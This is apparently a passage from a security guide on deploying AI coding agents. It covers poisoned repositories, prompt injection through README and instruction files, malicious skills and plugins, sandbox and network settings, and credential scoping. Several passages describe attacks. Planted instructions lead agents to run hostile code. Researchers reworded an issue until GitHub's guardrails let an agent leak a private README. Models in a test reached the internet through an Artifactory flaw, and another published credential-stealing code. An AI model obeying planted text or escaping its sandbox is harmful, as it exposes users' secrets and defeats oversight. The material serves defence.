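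### How the task changes the odds

The same poisoned repository can be much more dangerous for one job than for another. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, running GPT-5.4, on four kinds of work in copies of 20 real repositories, with about 480 runs for each kind. Code planted in the copies tried to send a secret to a simulated outside server, and Codex could act without asking permission.

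| Job | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Running the tests | 45.5% |
| Installing and building the project | 24.9% |
| Adding a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fixing a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running tests was more than five times as dangerous as fixing a bug. Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold difference, which does not match their own figures. The planted code was in a test file for both jobs, so its location does not explain the gap. The researchers think agents fixing bugs read and change code more selectively and are less likely to execute the poisoned file. The jobs ranked similarly by danger with GPT-5.5, with OpenCode, another agent program, and with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code was the most resistant overall.

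The agent is also least likely to warn anyone during test runs. In a further comparison, when the agent had opened the poisoned file, it raised an alarm in 35.7% of installation jobs but only 11.3% of test runs. For example, while installing axios, a popular JavaScript library, the agent examined the package's configuration, found a suspicious script and reported it. When asked to run the axios tests, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test setup and executed it.

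A policy should list reading and running as separate permissions. Approval to read a repository should not include permission to run its tests, even though running them sounds harmless.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. Warnings increased, but successful attacks did not fall significantly, often because the warning came after the code had run.

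Written rules worked better in another experiment. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, asked an agent to explain unfamiliar codebases, each containing a planted instruction to run a script. An AGENTS.md file that told the agent not to execute scripts found in the repository cut the attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. The studies probably differ because an agent can explain a codebase without running anything, while an agent asked to run tests cannot obey such a rule and still finish. Written rules are worth adding to reading jobs, but about one attack in ten still succeeded.

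### Where the text is placed

Day and colleagues at the bank Capital One also varied where they planted the instruction. Instruction files were the most effective place, because the model receives them in every session as trusted guidance. Attacks planted in source files succeeded in 38% of sessions when the file was two folder levels below the top, 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four, mainly because the agent opened deeper files less often.

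The instruction's position in the file also mattered, but its effect depended on how the text looked. When the instruction was plain text in a README, the agent obeyed it in 8% of the sessions in which it read the file if the text was at the top, and in 2% if it was at the end. When the instruction was disguised as a system message, the end of the file was the most effective place, at 20%. A reviewer who skims only the opening lines of each document would miss it there.

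These figures come from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and one kind of planted instruction, and current commercial models may behave differently. Based on them, a reviewer with an hour could reasonably start with instruction files, then read the README and the source files near the top of the project. The figures do not justify skipping the other files, because an attacker who knows where reviewers stop can plant instructions elsewhere.

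### A repository with nothing to find

In the 0DIN attack described in the first section, the harmful command arrived only at run time, so reading every file in the repository would not have exposed it. The attackers could also change the command at any time without changing the repository, so a clean test one day would not show that the repository was safe the next.

A repository that downloads code or commands while it runs should stay in the unknown class until someone has replaced each download with a fixed, reviewed copy. If the project cannot work without a live download, agents should run it only on a disposable machine, and a person should decide whether to allow the connection it needs.

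Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a set-up command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script fetches. This would help developers who read the output, but many let agents install things so that they don't have to read it.

### When the agent finds the repository itself

A developer may choose the repository, but an agent with web search can also find one on its own, and criminals have taken advantage of this. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories published under roughly 6,600 profiles. More than 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services such as email or databases. Public directories of agent tools listed them more than 600 times.

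In these repositories, attackers copied real projects or impersonated their developers, in one case with a username that differed by a single character. The READMEs had instructions to download and run a package, which installed software that steals saved passwords and live login sessions. The harm was possible because the victim ran the package on an ordinary work computer with those sessions open.

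Island gave three AI products simple requests without links. When Claude Code looked for a free skill for writing video prompts, it recommended a legitimate project but also offered a malicious one as an alternative, with the attacker's installation steps. In other runs it noticed the suspicious contents and refused. When asked for a free server that connects to Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository first.

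Island, which sells a secure browser to companies, does not say how many requests it tried, so its tests do not show how often this happens. The agents only passed on instructions, which a person would still have had to follow. An agent with permission to install software could have followed them itself. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the campaign's repositories, though a download does not necessarily mean someone was harmed.

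An agent may suggest a repository but should not approve one. Anything it finds starts as unknown, regardless of how many stars or directory listings it has. Island also advises rejecting any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded executable, since legitimate ones normally consist of readable source code. This is a useful first filter because a developer can apply it in seconds, before anyone starts a review.

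### Pinning and checking the pin

Unless a company pins a dependency or tool to the exact version it reviewed, the next installation may bring in different code. Red Hat found that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin installs the current code on the project's default branch.

The pin has to refer to something the publisher cannot change. Version tags do not qualify, because a repository's owner can move a tag to different code. *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (Crosley, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that many projects use to scan for vulnerabilities. A project pinned to one of those tags would have received whatever code the attackers chose.

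Anthropic's *Plugins reference* describes a similar label for plugins, a version field that fixes the plugin until someone changes the field. The field does not pin certain kinds of plugin. A commit hash is safer because it is a 40-character fingerprint calculated from the content, so different code has a different hash.

A commit hash protects users only if the software checks the code against it. In September 2026, the security firm Air Security published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces pinned each plugin to a reviewed commit, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested that commit without confirming that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

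Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that users did not have to do anything because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. The swap could therefore reach a plugin installed months earlier. The replacement code would then have the same access as the employee running the agent.

Air Security demonstrated the flaw with working test attacks, but a real attacker would also have needed control of a plugin that people use. The firm has evidence that this is realistic, because in separate research it found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that somebody had taken over from their original maintainers. Air Security sells its own plugin marketplace, so it benefits from alarm about the others, but Anthropic and OpenAI both considered the flaw serious enough to fix.

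Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 fix the flaw. Google has retired Gemini CLI without fixing it and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when the flaw became public. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own platform prevents the trick, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

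Organisations should install the fixed versions and compare the hash of the installed code with the approved one after every installation or update. A script outside the agent should do the comparison, because the agent's own report was wrong in this case. Background plugin updates should stay off unless the company's catalogue supplies them. Island recommends an inventory of every skill, server and plugin in use, with its source, commit, version and hash. The security team can then find the affected machines in minutes when it receives a warning about a bad version.

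### Package mirrors and waiting periods

Pinning fixes a package's version, but controlling its source requires an internal mirror, a company server that stores copies of approved packages. Agents install from the mirror instead of from public indexes such as npm or PyPI (the main index of Python packages). The reviewed copy stays available even if the publisher alters or deletes the original. A mirror also helps because language models are prone to requesting packages that do not exist. Trent notes that attackers can register these invented names in advance and wait for someone to install them. A mirror that holds only approved packages returns an error instead.

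Some mirrors automatically fetch any package a user requests and keep a copy. These save bandwidth but also pass on poisoned releases. A mirror also gives no protection if the agent can still reach the public index directly, so that access has to be blocked too.

A waiting period before adopting new releases gives others time to discover a poisoned one. Two incidents suggest that even a short wait can help. The malicious Claude Code extension from the first section was available for about 11 hours. In one of Anthropic's security tests last summer, Claude Mythos 5 published a Python package containing credential-stealing code to the real public index. Trent reports that the package was available for roughly an hour and that 15 real systems ran it before the index's defences removed it. A company that waited one day before adopting any release would have avoided both.

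Waiting before using a new release does much less against attacks that nobody notices quickly. New AI-themed FakeGit repositories peaked in April, but Island didn't publish its findings until July. When Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 hidden attacks in their study in November, 34 were still online, including some that attackers had posted months earlier. A week-old release is safer than one published the same day, but it still needs a review.

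The same delay also postpones security fixes. A company that applies 30 fixes a year and waits seven days before each adds a total of 210 days of exposure to known flaws across those packages, and attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw in the old version. With Plugin4Shell, for example, a company that held back new versions of its coding agents would have kept the vulnerable ones for longer.

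A sensible default is to wait a week before adopting routine releases, and to let a named person waive the wait for a fix to a flaw that affects the company. That person should confirm the flaw in a security notice from a source other than the package itself, because an attacker can label a poisoned release as an urgent fix. Someone should then read what changed and run the new version on a disposable machine before it reaches the mirror, which may take an hour for a small fix. Pinned versions also need a regular check against new security notices, or the company will keep using a reviewed version after its flaws become public.

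## Confining the agent's shell, files and network

Reviewing and pinning code makes an agent less likely to run something hostile. But reviewers still miss things, and an agent can do damage with clean code by making a mistake. For this reason, every class of repository in the previous section is opened in a sandbox or on a disposable machine. The organisation has to choose these environments and decide which files and network addresses an agent can reach from them.

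### How a sandbox limits a process

When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system starts the command with fewer rights than the developer has. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that every process the command starts inherits the same limits. If the agent runs a test suite that starts a script, and the script starts a download tool, the download tool is as restricted as the test suite.

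A rule enforced by the agent's own program is weaker. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the program can inspect a command before running it but can't monitor what the command does once it starts. A ban on a download tool therefore fails when a permitted script calls that tool.

macOS and Linux have sandboxing tools that suit coding agents, called Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Windows had none, so OpenAI built its own. The first version changed environment variables so that common programs sent their network traffic to a dead address. Git and package installers failed as intended, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect. The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. The price is that someone with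 administrator rights has to set it up.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and that an agent that can write anywhere could tamper with system files to regain network access.

### Four places to run an agent

| Environment | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | Cost to developers |
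|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox on a laptop | Commands that write outside the project or contact unapproved addresses | Readable files, tools that run outside the sandbox, and the laptop's kernel (the core of its operating system) | Little set-up, but some tools stop working |
| Container | Access to any of the laptop's files that nobody shared with it | The shared project folder, credentials inside the container, and the laptop's kernel | Someone has to build and maintain the image |
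| Disposable virtual machine | The same, plus direct attacks on the laptop's kernel | Whatever someone copies in, and any network it can reach | The most set-up, and a separate copy of code and tools |
| Vendor-hosted environment | Access to the laptop | Code and configured secrets on the vendor's machines | Almost no set-up, but the vendor needs access to the code |

A laptop sandbox is the easiest kind to adopt, partly because it saves developers work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as a way to interrupt them less often, since a command that can do little harm can run without approval. Codex's sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's must be enabled, and on Windows it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

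Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers on the laptop and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. A sandbox rule that hides a key from shell commands therefore doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool from reading it. According to University of Vermont guidance, permission rules cover the file tools and sandbox rules cover the shell, so an administrator has to set both. In *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic recommends the built-in sandbox for everyday work but considers it insufficient for fully unattended runs. For those, it suggests a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, a test release that puts the whole agent under the same kind of limits.

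Some common tools don't work in the sandbox. In Claude Code these include Docker, which runs containers, and most database clients. The usual fix is to exclude the tool from the sandbox, so it runs with the developer's full access. Excluding Docker isn't worth the risk, because an agent could edit the file that tells Docker what to start and then start it outside the sandbox. A team that relies on Docker should run the whole agent in a virtual machine instead.

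A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but uses the host computer's kernel. NVIDIA warns that code inside a container could exploit a kernel flaw to take over the host. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that a malicious project can steal anything in a development container, including Codex's login, if Codex runs there with Codex's own sandbox off. OpenAI advises using that set-up only with trusted repositories.

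A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is the better choice for unknown code. Wiesen rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine for everyday Codex use because the agent needs the developer's actual files and tools. A review of a stranger's library needs neither, so using a virtual machine for it is a small inconvenience. NVIDIA considers the extra computing time modest next to the time the model takes. It recommends destroying the machine after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, because credentials and code from earlier jobs build up on old machines.

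Vendor-hosted environments work like a virtual machine that the vendor maintains. Codex's cloud version installs dependencies with network access, then disconnects the network and removes any configured secrets before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from a poisoned package that runs code during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available. For an unknown repository, the organisation should configure no secrets.

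None of these choices keeps code private from the model's provider, because the agent still sends the model whatever it reads.

### File rules

The agent should be able to write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and nowhere else. Reading needs tighter limits than the vendors set. By default, both Codex and Claude Code's sandbox let commands read almost the whole disk, and Anthropic has no built-in list of credential files to protect. At a minimum, the policy should make these unreadable:

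- SSH keys and code-signing keys
- configuration folders for cloud services, such as `~/.aws` and `~/.kube`
- logins saved by code-hosting and package tools
- browser profiles, which hold saved passwords and live sessions
- `.env` files, where many projects keep their secrets
- other projects' folders

Any such list will miss something, such as the folder of a newly installed tool. Blocking the whole home folder and reopening only the current project is safer. Claude Code supports this because a rule for a narrower path overrides a broader one. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a Codex profile that goes further, blocking the entire disk except the project and the system files that common tools need.

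NVIDIA recommends limiting what the agent can read, but calls only three controls mandatory: blocking unapproved network connections, writes outside the project and writes to agent configuration. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* gives the university's developers the same advice with the same priorities. An organisation whose laptops hold production keys should make the reading limits mandatory too, because an attacker who gets past the network rules can steal whatever the agent can read.

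Some rules cover less than their names suggest. On Linux, Codex may look for `.env` files only to a set folder depth, so a deeply nested one can remain readable. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator's ban on reading a file on Windows applies to Codex's file tools but not to its shell commands. Claude Code has the opposite gap, so it makes sense to test both file tools and shell commands.

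### Why the agent must not edit its own settings

An agent's settings control which commands it may run, what starts automatically and which outside services it uses. Many of those commands run outside the sandbox. If a planted instruction leads an agent to add a hook to its settings, the hook can run with the developer's full access at the next session, even though the agent never left the sandbox. Adding a line to an instruction file is a slower way to get the same result.

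NVIDIA wants a complete ban on agents changing these files, even with the developer's approval. Anyone who needs to change them does so by hand.

The vendors already protect many of these files. Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only inside the project. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, hooks, skills and list of MCP servers, and to several files that run code automatically, such as Git hooks and shell start-up files. Neither vendor lists the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md as protected, so an organisation that follows NVIDIA's advice has to add them. In Claude Code, the added rule has to cover the file-editing tool as well as shell commands.

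Anthropic's sandbox runtime has another gap on Linux. It builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent clones later in the session.

An agent has to be able to edit build scripts and tests, which a developer may later run in a normal terminal with no sandbox. OpenAI therefore advises treating changes to such files as sensitive. The developer should read the changes before running the files, or run the files in the same sandbox as the agent.

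### Network rules

The agent's environment should block egress, meaning outgoing network traffic, by default. If a job needs a connection, the administrator adds its address to an allow list. Claude Code sends traffic from commands through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against the list. Codex can do the same, but its proxy is a separate setting. If someone turns on network access for commands without the proxy, Codex allows unrestricted connections.

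Each address on the list can carry data out and bring hostile content in, as the table shows for some common ones.

| Destination | What it can leak | What it can deliver | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Files uploaded to an attacker's account | The model's responses | Allow for the agent program, block for its commands |
| Public code host, such as GitHub | Files pushed to a stranger's repository, or text posted in an issue | Any public code or text | Copy the repository first, then block |
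| Public package index | Files published inside a package | Poisoned releases | Block, and use the company's mirror |
| Company package mirror | Little, if agents can only download | Any bad package that passed review | Allow for internal and reviewed code |
| Open web | Data included in the address of a request | Planted instructions | Block, or use cached search results |

The PromptArmor demonstration described earlier used the first of these routes, through Anthropic's servers. This route is easy to block with a laptop sandbox because the agent program contacts the model from outside the sandbox, so its shell commands never need that connection. In a container, the agent program and its commands normally share a network, so the commands can reach any address the agent program can. Anthropic suggests running the command sandbox inside the container as a second layer, which would allow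 a shorter list of permitted addresses for the commands.

Claude Code's proxy normally checks the hostname a program supplies against an allow list and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a server that isn't on the list, and that broad entries such as `github.com` can be used to send out stolen data. Companies that need stronger protection can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they then have to run it and install its certificate in every sandbox.

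Network limits should also cover addresses on the company's own network. On a cloud server, for example, any program can sometimes get the server's credentials by sending a request to a special local address. Codex blocks local and private addresses by default, even when an approved hostname leads to one. OpenAI describes this check as a best effort and recommends additional network controls if an attacker might manipulate DNS, the system that turns hostnames into addresses. NVIDIA also recommends restricting agents to trusted DNS servers, because a DNS lookup can itself be used to send data out.

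### OpenAI's settings, line by line

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Codex settings it uses for its own staff. They are a useful starting point, but several lines need changes before another company copies them.

| Setting | Effect | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` | Sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent | A model, not a person, makes many of the decisions |
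| `writable_roots = ["~/development"]` | Makes the developer's whole projects folder writable | An agent working on one project can change another |
| `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]` | Rules out running Codex without a sandbox | Both modes can read most of the disk by default |
| `allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]` | Limits web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages | A stored page can still contain planted instructions |
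| `enabled = true`, under the network heading | Starts the proxy that enforces the address rules | It doesn't give commands network access by itself |
| `allow_local_binding = true` | Lets commands use services on the same computer | It also loosens the guard on private addresses |
| `denied_domains = ["pastebin.com"]` | Blocks a site where anyone can post text | Similar sites still go to the reviewer |
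| `allowed_domains = ["login.microsoftonline.com", "*.openai.com"]` | Allows a Microsoft sign-in address and OpenAI's subdomains without asking | `*.openai.com` is an outside destination for every other company |
| Command rules for `gh pr` (`view` and `list`) and `kubectl` (`get`, `describe` and `logs`) | Let these commands run outside the sandbox without approval | They use the developer's own access |

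The writable folder is the setting most worth changing. It saves developers from repeated requests when they work on several projects, but it also lets an agent misled by a poisoned repository alter an internal one next to it. Listing only the two or three folders a job needs would be almost as convenient.

The command rules mostly cover commands that display information, but some of that information can be untrusted or secret. `gh pr view` prints text from pull requests, which anyone could have written on a public project. `kubectl get` lists resources on a computing cluster, which can include stored passwords if the developer's account is allowed to read them. An organisation that copies the `kubectl get` rule should first check what that account can see.

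The domain list contains no package index, so an agent that needs to install something from one has to ask. Users can still add domains of their own, because the published lines don't include `managed_allowed_domains_only`, the OpenAI setting that prevents this. Any company that relies on the list to protect secrets should turn that setting on.

### Stricter settings for unknown code

OpenAI's settings suit employees working mostly on their own company's code. A job that opens an unknown repository should change almost every line:

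1. Run Codex on a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials.
2. Use the profile that blocks the whole disk except for the project and common tools.
3. Leave network access for commands off, with no allowed addresses.
4. Turn off web search and every MCP server.
5. Remove the rules that let commands run outside the sandbox.
6. Set the approval policy to `never`, so that Codex cannot ask to leave the sandbox.

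With the last setting, a blocked command simply fails. Some tests won't run as a result, but nobody can approve a dangerous request out of habit, and a planted instruction can't get Auto-review to allow one.

If the job needs dependencies, a script should fetch them from the company's package server before the agent starts, without running their installation scripts. If the job only involves reading code, the `read-only` mode with the `never` approval policy limits Codex to reading files. These settings enforce the separation between reading and running that the previous section recommended.

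An administrator can easily lose these protections without noticing. If any configuration file still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses its older sandbox settings and ignores the newer profile from step 2. To prevent this, the administrator can remove the older settings and set a central list of permitted profiles.

### How the boundary fails

Sandboxes can have flaws of their own, and Claude Code's has had a few. A user can stop Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox, but before version 2.1.285, a setting in a stranger's repository could override that choice. Any settings file could also choose the proxy that commands used, unless the administrator had locked network settings. Until version 2.1.284, the proxy would connect to whatever address an approved hostname pointed to, including services on the developer's own machine. Updates fixed all three problems, so the policy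 should specify a minimum version.

If the sandbox can't start because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead, and every organisation that depends on the sandbox should use it. Codex won't run a command when the system can't enforce the chosen profile. But if Codex can't download the rules that an administrator distributes through OpenAI's cloud service, and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. Installing the same rules as a file on each machine avoids that failure.

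The services that support a sandbox are also part of the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models in a test environment without direct internet access had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a package registry proxy. The company mirror recommended in the previous section is the same kind of service. It should run on its own machine, receive security fixes quickly and have no open internet connection. A mirror can work without that connection if it holds only approved packages, which a separate process can deliver, but not if it fetches packages on request.

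### Checking that the limits hold

Only testing shows what the agent can do, because a settings file records what an administrator intended. The tests below need a fake key, a fake `.env` file and a small test server that the company controls. An administrator should run them on each operating system in use.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Have the agent create a file in the home folder, once with a shell command and once with its file tool | Both attempts fail |
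| Have it read the fake key and the fake `.env` file in the same two ways | All four attempts fail |
| Have it edit its settings, a Git hook and AGENTS.md | Every attempt fails |
| Have a command contact the test server, which isn't on the allow list | The command fails, and the server's log shows no request |
| Repeat with a program that ignores proxy settings | The same |
| Have it install one package from the company mirror and one from a public index | Only the first succeeds |
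| On a spare Linux machine, remove bubblewrap and start the agent | The agent refuses to start or to run commands |

The administrator should ask the agent to run each command, because in Claude Code a command that a person types at the prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and so does not test it. If the agent offers to retry outside the sandbox, the administrator should decline and record the offer, since a developer in a hurry might accept it.

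Codex also has a `codex sandbox` command that runs any program under its limits without involving the model. For Claude Code, `/sandbox` shows the active restrictions and `claude doctor` reports several kinds of faulty rule. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is a free tool that runs inside a sandbox and lists what it can reach, which helps find openings nobody thought to test. An agent that runs the tool could alter the report before anyone sees it, and ControlPlane doesn't yet guard against that, so the administrator should start the tool directly where the sandbox allows it.

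The tests take perhaps an hour the first time, and a script can repeat most of them. They should run again after every update to the agent or the operating system, and whenever someone adds an address to the allow list or excludes a tool from the sandbox.

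## Giving the agent credentials and API access

A credential lets an agent act on systems outside its sandbox, such as a code host, cloud account or payment service, through their APIs. The sandbox's rules don't apply on those systems. If a request comes with a valid token, the server normally carries it out, regardless of who wrote the instruction behind it. For each agent job, the organisation has to decide whether the agent needs a credential and, if so, the minimum permissions it should have.

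### Four ways to give an agent access

The options below run from the safest to the riskiest.

| Option | How it works | What a hijacker of the agent gains | When the next option is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | A script with its own login fetches the files beforehand, and a person or another script submits the result | The files in the session | The agent must query or change a live system during the job |
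| Credential proxy | A program outside the agent's environment holds the credential and makes the call | Any request the proxy permits, until the job ends | A tool insists on holding its own credential |
| Short-lived token | A login service issues a token for one task, which soon expires | The token's powers until it expires, even from another computer | The service cannot issue such tokens |
| Standing token | A key works until someone revokes it | The key's powers, possibly for months | None: this is the last resort |

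Many coding jobs need no credential. To fix a bug, write tests or explain a library, an agent needs the files and the tools to run them, and a script can put both in place before the agent starts. The script should then remove its own login, which Git may have saved in the project's settings.

With a credential proxy, the agent sends its request without a key. The proxy checks the request against a list of permitted operations. If the request is permitted, the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. The agent never has the key, so nobody can trick it into giving the key away, but a hijacked agent can still request anything on the list. A proxy that adds the key to every request without checking it still prevents theft of the key but doesn't limit misuse.

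Some products pass the secret to a program when it starts. TechInformed describes 1Password's connection to Codex, which keeps secrets off the disk and out of the text the model receives. This is much better than storing a key in a settings file, but the program still receives the real secret. If the program is a test suite that contains malicious code, that code can read the secret.

A short-lived token makes sense for command-line tools that won't work through a proxy. For access to GitHub, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps, which are accounts for software, over personal tokens because they offer automatic token renewal and finer control over scope (the resources and operations a token permits).

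A standing token is acceptable only when the service offers no other kind of credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US standards agency, explains that an ordinary API key doesn't prove who is using it, so it works for anyone who finds it. People often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. The security firm GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of them still worked. GitGuardian partly blames set-up guides that tell users to put keys there.

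Nobody should type a secret into an agent's session either, because the harness would send it to the model provider again with every later round. NIST warns that agents can ask for credentials partway through a task, and notes that MCP's specification advises against using its question feature for sensitive information.

### What scope and lifetime are worth

A simple way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of repositories each one gives access to by the hours it stays valid. A token for 400 repositories that lasts 90 days exposes 400 × 90 × 24 = 864,000 repository-hours, compared with one repository-hour for a token that covers a single repository for an hour.

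| Token | Repository-hours | What a thief could copy in one visit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 repositories, 90 days | 864,000 | All 400 |
| One repository, 90 days | 2,160 | One |
| 400 repositories, one hour | 400 | All 400 |
| One repository, one hour | 1 | One |

The middle rows show the limits of the measure. The token for 400 repositories has the lower figure but is more dangerous if an attacker controls the agent while it is running, because software can copy hundreds of repositories in well under an hour. A short lifetime mainly helps when someone finds the token later, in a log or a forgotten file. Narrow scope limits the damage in both cases, so an organisation that can restrict only scope or lifetime should restrict scope.

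Repository-hours also weight every repository equally and don't account for whether the token has write access. One repository containing the company's release scripts could easily matter more than the other 399.

Some tokens are also harder to use if stolen. NIST points to a standard called DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key that the holder must use with each request. A copied token is useless without the key, although code running inside the agent's environment might be able to use the key too.

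The service or proxy should check permissions on every request, because an expiry date works only if it is enforced. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then rely on the saved answer. In its example, an attacker takes over one component of a customer-support agent, and the agent can still reach account functions through an old decision.

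### GitHub's agents without secrets

GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched this year, runs a coding agent as an automated job on GitHub's servers. A team writes the instructions in plain text, and an event such as a new issue starts the job. In an ordinary job of this kind, all programs share one virtual machine and can read the keys in its environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how the company separated the agent from those keys:

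1. The agent runs in its own container, and a firewall limits its internet access to approved addresses.
2. The key for the model provider stays in another container, the API proxy. The agent sends its model requests there.
3. The credentials for tools stay in a third container, the MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers and passes on the agent's requests.
4. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, which separate jobs check and apply.

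Each boundary also produces a log. The firewall records network destinations, the API proxy records model requests and the gateway records tool calls, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

The container still gives the agent access to much of the virtual machine, because coding work needs compilers and other tools. *Under the hood* describes a read-only view of the machine's whole disk, with selected folders hidden. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a mode that gives the agent read-only access to some system folders, write access to the home and temporary folders, and some environment variables. In either case, an earlier step in the job could leave a secret where the agent can read it, so a team that uses the product should avoid logging in to other services before the agent starts.

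*Security Architecture* cautions against treating the model proxy as a barrier to code already running in the agent's container. A poisoned package there could not read the model key, but it could probably send its own requests through the proxy at the company's expense.

### A private repository leaked without a stolen key

In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs showed how an attack it called GitLost could make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows publish private material without anyone stealing a credential.

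SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes how researchers at Noma got an agent to leak a file from a private repository. The agent ran whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue and posted a comment in reply. It had read access to the organisation's public and private repositories. In a public repository, Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and asked for, among other things, the contents of a private repository's README. The agent posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails blocked some versions of the request, but the researchers reworded it until one worked.

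According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, no code fix exists. Noma proposed adding a warning about sharing keys between repositories to GitHub's documentation, but GitHub had not added it when the findings came out.

SecurityWeek calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. GitHub's documentation partly supports both views. By default, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones, so someone must add a token before the agent can read other private repositories. The tools can then read everything the token covers unless the team also changes the `allowed-repos` setting. Adding a broad token to solve one problem can therefore expose all of the organisation's repositories to anyone who files an issue.

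The 2025 leak through GitHub's connector for agents, described earlier, had the same cause. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector had no bug and could see private data because it worked through the user's account. Invariant Labs first reported the problem in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that developers could avoid the leak by checking each action, but that many probably allow them all.

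A session that takes in unreviewed text should have access only to what every reader of its output is already allowed to see. A job that answers the public should therefore have access only to public repositories. In GitLost, anyone could write to the session by filing an issue and anyone could read the agent's comment, so a stranger could read whatever the agent could read without having the token.

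A company could instead keep the private access and make the agent's replies private, but this is harder to get right. The agent might still reveal data by another route, and planted text could lead it to change private code. The policy can use a simpler rule: **one session must not combine public input with private repositories.** Public input means text from outsiders that nobody at the company has reviewed. A pinned, reviewed copy of a library doesn't count, because otherwise the rule would forbid most software development.

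The token should enforce this rule, because an instruction to the agent can fail. A job that starts from a public issue should receive a token for that repository only. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the team should also set `allowed-repos` to `current`. In public repositories, GitHub's default filter also keeps the agent's GitHub tools from showing it content below a set level of trust. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the `approved` level covers content from owners, members and collaborators. A job that answers strangers has to relax that filter, so it needs the narrow token most.

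When a public bug report concerns private code, a developer can read the report, describe the problem in their own words and give that description to a second session. Pasting the report would also copy any instructions planted in it.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

Many developers let an agent use their own login because it already works everywhere. But the agent then has all of the developer's permissions, and the logs don't show which of them took an action.

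A developer's login covers everything the developer does, from reading the wiki to restarting a server, but an agent job needs only a small part of that access. If the agent uses that login, an administrator can't restrict the agent's access without also restricting the developer's, and revoking the login after an incident locks the developer out too.

Logs become unreliable when an agent uses a developer's credentials, because the agent's actions appear under the developer's name. If an agent using Alice's credentials deletes a database while she is asleep, the log shows that Alice deleted it. NIST calls this a loss of non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. The Five Eyes guidance describes an attacker who approves payments through a purchasing agent's trusted account. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

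Giving the agent a separate identity can instead give its users too much access. If a company sets up one powerful agent account that everybody can use, a junior employee may be able to use it to do things their own account would refuse. In another Five Eyes example, an agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system. An insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

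The agent should have only the permissions that its job needs and that the person who started it also has. If the job may edit three repositories and Alice has access to two of them, her agent should get access to those two. The log should record both the person and the agent, for example by attributing a change to Alice's dependency-update agent.

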